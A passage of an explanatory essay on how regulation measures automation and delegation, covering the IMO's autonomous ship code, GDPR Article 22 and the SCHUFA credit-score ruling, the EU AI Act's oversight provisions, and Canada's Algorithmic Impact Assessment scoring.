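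The IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes one test instead of the four degrees. A ship is autonomous if its technology is "designed and verified to control actions without human intervention". This test is stricter than a level that reflects only the designer's intent, because the technology must also be verified. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument. The IMO plans to have a mandatory version in force in 2032.

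Defining autonomous ships by a single test, the absence of human assistance, has not settled how much autonomy a ship may have. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found that a late draft used this definition while also requiring human oversight and control. She doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under such rules. The definition and the requirement may be compatible if oversight only means watching, as when an officer watches software pay out loans. But if oversight includes stepping in, the ship no longer operates without human intervention.

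Delegates still wanted more detail than one test provides. In IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session*, one state raised the possibility of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for ships "of higher levels of autonomy". Another view was that a ship's records should describe how its remote or autonomous control systems function and what their limits are. Such records would be more useful than a single degree for measuring delegation, though inspectors would have to check each function.

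The committee also decided that the code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore, so responsibility is a poor guide to how much has been delegated, as it is in a level 2 car.

### Automated decisions in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes decisions made by machines alone from all others. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for example when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result.

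In terms of D, the article applies only to decisions that pass two thresholds, one for size and one for level of automation. A refused loan is significant enough to pass the first, while the choice of an advertisement usually is not. In the loan office from the first section, the article would cover the 300 applications that software decides alone, but seemingly not the 500 that an officer decides after seeing a recommendation.

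The Court of Justice of the EU made that escape less certain in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay their debts and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score almost always led to refusal.

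This ruling depends on how people use a score, not only on whether someone signs the decision, so it can distinguish between two banks at the same level of automation. In the earlier example, a recommendation moved the approval rate by 30 percentage points at one bank and by 80 at another. The second bank's officers very probably draw strongly on the recommendation, while lawyers could dispute whether the first bank's do. If the ruling covered all 500 assisted loans, the share of decisions under Article 22 would rise from 30% to 80%.

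The court gave no figure for "strongly", and any figure would be hard to check. Agreement between officers and software does not by itself prove that the software influenced the officers. The bureau also has to know how its customers use the score, which they may not want to reveal.

European data protection authorities had already warned companies against faking human involvement to avoid the article. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This rules out an officer who signs 300 automated decisions without reading them, but an inspector later sees only the signatures and can't tell from them whether the officer read the decisions.

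The EU's AI Act refers to levels of autonomy but doesn't list any. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which its recitals explain as having some degree of independence from human involvement. Software that recommends a loan and software that grants one can both qualify as AI systems. The Act bases its heaviest duties on a system's purpose, so software that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk whether it advises an officer or decides alone.

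Article 14 also refers to autonomy, requiring human oversight of high-risk systems to match the risks, the "level of autonomy" and the context. Because the law sets no scale for autonomy, a bank and a regulator could agree about everything the software does and still disagree about how much oversight it needs. But the lack of a scale also prevents companies from keeping their systems just below a numbered threshold.

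### Canada's points

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the closest of these instruments to a weighted total. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Answers about the project, the algorithm, the data and the likely effects earn points, and the score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. A score up to 25% is impact level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV.

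A system that makes decisions alone scores only a few points higher than one that supports an officer, out of a maximum of well over 100. This is reasonable for a tool that estimates harm, since a fully automated decision about a parking permit may matter less than a recommendation to refuse someone asylum. But because the difference is so small, one can infer almost nothing from the impact level about how much a department has delegated.

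At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The score therefore works more like v than w, because it measures the stakes and then caps the automation.

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and they can lower their scores by taking precautions such as consulting experts and testing the data for bias. If they earn at least 80% of the points for precautions, the tool reduces the impact score by 15%. A system with a score of 54% would drop to about 46%, which would move it from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The precautions may improve the system, but a department near a boundary has a strong reason to describe them generously. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can read the answers, but they would need access to the system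 to check them.
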